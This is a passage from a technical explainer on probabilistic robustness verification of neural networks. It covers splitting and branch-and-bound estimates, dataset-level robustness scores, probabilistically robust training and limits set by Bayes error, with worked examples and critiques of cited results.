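If nine rounds each keep 10% of their inputs, and 30% of the inputs in the last round are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

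Webb's team tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and that the other 328 held. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and none for the rest, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172, even with ten billion samples for each. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare them.

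Any violation found this way is real, but a result of zero doesn't prove that there are no violations. The method stops when its estimate falls below a preset minimum, and its random steps may never reach a small, isolated region of failures. Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, since the closest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

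Another shortcut uses an inequality. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* relies on a method called CC-Cert, in which the label is safe as long as a random quantity Z stays below a limit d. For any positive t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

The bound is valid if we know the expectation on the right, but in practice we have to estimate it from samples. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) warns that an underestimate can produce a false certificate. This is most likely when failures are rare, because a few extreme values of Z may dominate the expectation and a small sample can miss them all.

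### Bounds on the probability itself

Branch and bound can give guaranteed limits on a failure rate. At 69.2 degrees, a verifier would first split the range from 67.2 to 71.2 in half. It can prove that the lower half is all "normal", but the upper half contains both labels, so the failure rate is between 0% and 50%. Splitting the upper half at 70.2 shows that everything above 70.2 is "hot", which raises the lower limit to 25%. Another split, at 69.7, reduces the upper limit to 37.5%. Further splits would bring both limits as close as we like to the true rate of 30%.

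In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) do this with many inputs at once, using fast bound propagation to decide each box. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, their verifier took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas ordinary verification only involves determining whether one exists.

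The choice of where to split the input domain makes a big difference. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that runs the network on random inputs, concentrates on those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fits a decision tree that divides the domain along that boundary. In one test, an ACAS Xu network was not supposed to advise "clear of conflict" on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The method took 47 seconds to prove that the network complies with a probability of at least 98.4%. A leading earlier tool took 316 seconds to prove a lower bound of 93.3%, and basic branch and bound had not finished after two hours.

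ACAS Xu has only five inputs. For a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the lower and upper limits ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points across four tests, even though the network has only 100 ReLUs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as inputs are added.

For images, splitting on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative works better. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) added Gaussian noise to correctly classified images and tested whether the network keeps the right label with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of problems each method settled within two minutes. *PROVEN* (2018) bounds the probability with linear functions and doesn't split.

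| Network | PROVEN | Splitting inputs | Splitting ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 units | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 hidden layers | 3% | 0% | 33% |

(Where Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing ReLUs, the last column gives the better one.)

This method can also give certain answers in theory, but computing each piece's probability exactly takes too long for images. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate it by sampling and report a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. This weakens the case for the method, because plain sampling can reach the same confidence. If noise never changes the label, 180 runs of the network are enough to establish a failure rate below 5% at that confidence, however large the network is. Plain sampling needs many more runs only when the true rate is close to 5%.

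### Averages over a dataset

These methods can all assess one input at a time, and several groups have combined such results into a score for the whole network. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the probability that a random perturbation of one input causes a misclassification. It samples perturbations, records the scores of the wrong labels, fits a normal distribution to them, and computes how often a wrong label's score would be high enough to cause an error.

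Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, average these estimates over inputs from one class. Their score is the probability that a random perturbation changes the network's confidence in that class by less than a set amount. They call this global robustness, although it covers a sample of inputs and random perturbations rather than all inputs and all perturbations.

Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.7% accuracy, using 100 images per class, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 and a permitted change of 0.07. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and testing each class took less than 21 minutes. They conclude that some classes are significantly more robust than others, but their data hardly support this. They allow for an error of 5 percentage points, about 13 times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The aeroplane images also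 all showed the same model, the Airbus A320-200.

Even the 5-point error is optimistic. Levy's team used Hoeffding's inequality to put the chance of exceeding it below 0.16% for every class. The inequality depends on the range of possible values, which they took from the spread of their own estimates. For a quantity that can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the inequality gives no useful limit on the chance of exceeding a 5-point error with only 100 images.

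Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose an average called tower robustness. If Y is the true label of X, it is:

P(F(X + δ) = Y).

Tower robustness is accuracy on noisy inputs. It is named after the tower law, by which averaging over perturbations for each input and then over inputs gives the overall average. Certified accuracy at the same radius is a lower bound on tower robustness, because noise within that radius never causes an error at a certified input.

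Mu and Lim estimate it in two stages. For each test image, an exact binomial test decides whether noise causes errors at a rate of at most ρ, with a probability α of deciding wrongly. If a share p of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − ρ)(p − α)/(1 + α).

The fraction allows for wrong decisions by the test. The factor 1 − ρ allows for errors on images that pass. The bound treats images that don't pass as if noise always caused an error. With the default values of ρ = α = 0.1, the bound can't exceed 74%, even if every image passes. It rises as ρ and α get smaller.

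One study compared six training methods on the 10,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a network trained to withstand random noise had the best lower bound, just over 90.6%. Adversarial training came second, slightly above 80%. A network trained for certification had one of the lowest bounds, even when its certificates counted towards the score.

A simpler way to measure tower robustness is to add noise once to each of the 10,000 test images and compute the percentage classified correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true value is then at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. This method doesn't require setting a tolerance for each image.

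The tolerance carries useful information, although Mu and Lim want to remove it because it complicates comparisons. A tower robustness of 95% could mean that noise causes errors 5% of the time on every image, or that the network always gets 5% of images wrong and never fails on the rest. Counting the images whose error rate exceeds a tolerance distinguishes the two cases.

### Why random noise almost never finds the boundary

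A low failure rate under noise gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates and the decision boundary near it is flat, at half the maximum permitted ℓ2 distance. An attacker can change the label by moving straight towards the boundary and just past it.

Now draw a perturbation uniformly from the ball. It changes the label only if it lands in the cap that the boundary cuts off. For a ball of radius 1, let c be the point on the boundary closest to the centre. By Pythagoras, every point in the cap is within √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.866 of c. The cap therefore fits inside a ball of that radius, whose share of the original volume is:

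0.866¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

The cap's exact share is even smaller, about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so plain sampling has no realistic chance of finding it. A random perturbation spreads its length over all 1,000 coordinates and typically moves only about 3% of the radius in any one direction, but reaching the boundary takes a move of 50% of the radius.

A tolerance of 1% is therefore a weak requirement in high dimensions. In this example, a flat boundary cuts off 1% of the ball when its distance from the input is 7% of the radius. A network could pass the test at that input even though an attacker would need only 7% of the permitted distance to cross the boundary.

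Multi-level splitting could in principle detect the cap at half the radius, since it moves towards the boundary step by step. But it would still estimate the probability of a violation at about 10⁻⁶⁴, so the input would seem perfectly safe even though it is easy to attack.

Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee covers the worst case. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes it as certifying a radius up to a chosen failure probability α. This α is the risk that the random computation produces a false certificate, not a share of perturbations allowed to change the label. In the earlier example with a certified radius of 0.57, noise changed the original network's label about 1% of the time, and a tiny deliberate change might still do so. For the smoothed classifier, the certificate rules out a change of label from any perturbation within that radius, random or deliberate.

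### When nobody is attacking

The main argument for probabilistic robustness applies when sensor noise perturbs the input and no one can tamper with it. A perturbation with probability 10⁻⁶⁴ will then never occur in practice, so a network that gives up accuracy to withstand it gains nothing. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy networks lose this way.

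They count an image as robust if random noise causes an error with probability at most ρ. Training can't directly minimize the number of images that aren't robust, so they minimize the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, a measure investors use for the risk of large financial losses. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ρ = 1%.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Images within the 1% tolerance | Accuracy under attack |
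|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training is the best choice when there is no attacker. Adversarial training misclassifies about ten more images in every hundred, with or without noise. Under attack, however, both the probabilistically trained network and the ordinary one are almost always wrong. The noise column also estimates tower robustness, and its values for adversarial and probabilistic training are consistent with the lower bounds that Mu and Lim found for the same two methods.

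The column for the 1% tolerance is less precise than it looks because, according to Mu and Lim, Robey's team drew only 100 perturbations per image. If noise causes errors on an image 3% of the time, there is still a 19% chance that 100 draws will produce at most one error and the image will be counted as robust.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness can vanish in high dimensions. They consider two classes of points, each normally distributed around its own centre, and the best linear classifier for telling them apart. For any tolerance ρ above zero, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With no tolerance, the loss need not shrink. A classifier with some tolerance only has to keep the boundary far enough from a point that the cap beyond it makes up at most a share ρ of the ball, and that distance becomes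 a smaller and smaller fraction of the radius as d grows. Because the boundary can be this close, probabilistic robustness takes away little accuracy in this setting but also gives little protection against an attacker.

The argument about sensor noise also depends on having the right noise distribution, because a failure rate measured under one kind of noise may be far too low for another. The experiments change every pixel independently, whereas glare, dirt on a lens or a badly calibrated sensor affects many pixels or readings in the same way. If a thermometer always reads 1 degree too high, an engine at 69.2 degrees gives a reading of 70.2 every time, and the network always outputs "hot" instead of 30% of the time, as it would with independent noise.

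### Limits set by overlapping classes

No training method can eliminate all errors, because the same input can belong to different classes. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) shows that this overlap between classes also limits robust accuracy.

Suppose all readings from 0 to 100 degrees are equally likely. Engines that read below 70 are always normal and those that read above 80 are always hot, but readings in between come from normal and hot engines equally often. No classifier can be right more than half the time in that range, so the Bayes error is 5% and the best accuracy is 95%.

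Worst-case robustness at radius 2 lowers this limit. By the midpoint argument, robust readings with different labels must be more than 4 degrees apart, so some 4-degree gap contains no robust readings. The gap reduces robust accuracy least if it lies between 70 and 80 degrees, where the classifier would have been right only half the time. The reduction there is 2 percentage points, so robust accuracy can't exceed 93%.

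Tolerating some errors raises the limit on accuracy. If the perturbation is uniform and may cause an error up to 10% of the time, a reading has to be only 1.6 degrees from the threshold, so the gap shrinks to 3.2 degrees and the limit rises to 93.4%. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that, in general, the limit rises with the tolerance. It also proves that even the best classifier for probabilistic robustness has an error rate at least as high as the Bayes error for worst-case robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

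In the temperature example, the tolerance reduces the effective radius only from 2 degrees to 1.6. In 1,000 dimensions, a tolerance of 1% reduces it about fourteenfold for a flat boundary, so overlapping classes should restrict probabilistic robustness much less than worst-case robustness. Some of the overlap may also come from mistakes in collecting and labelling the data, which the Bayes error includes. Correcting the labels could raise the limit on robustness without changing the network.
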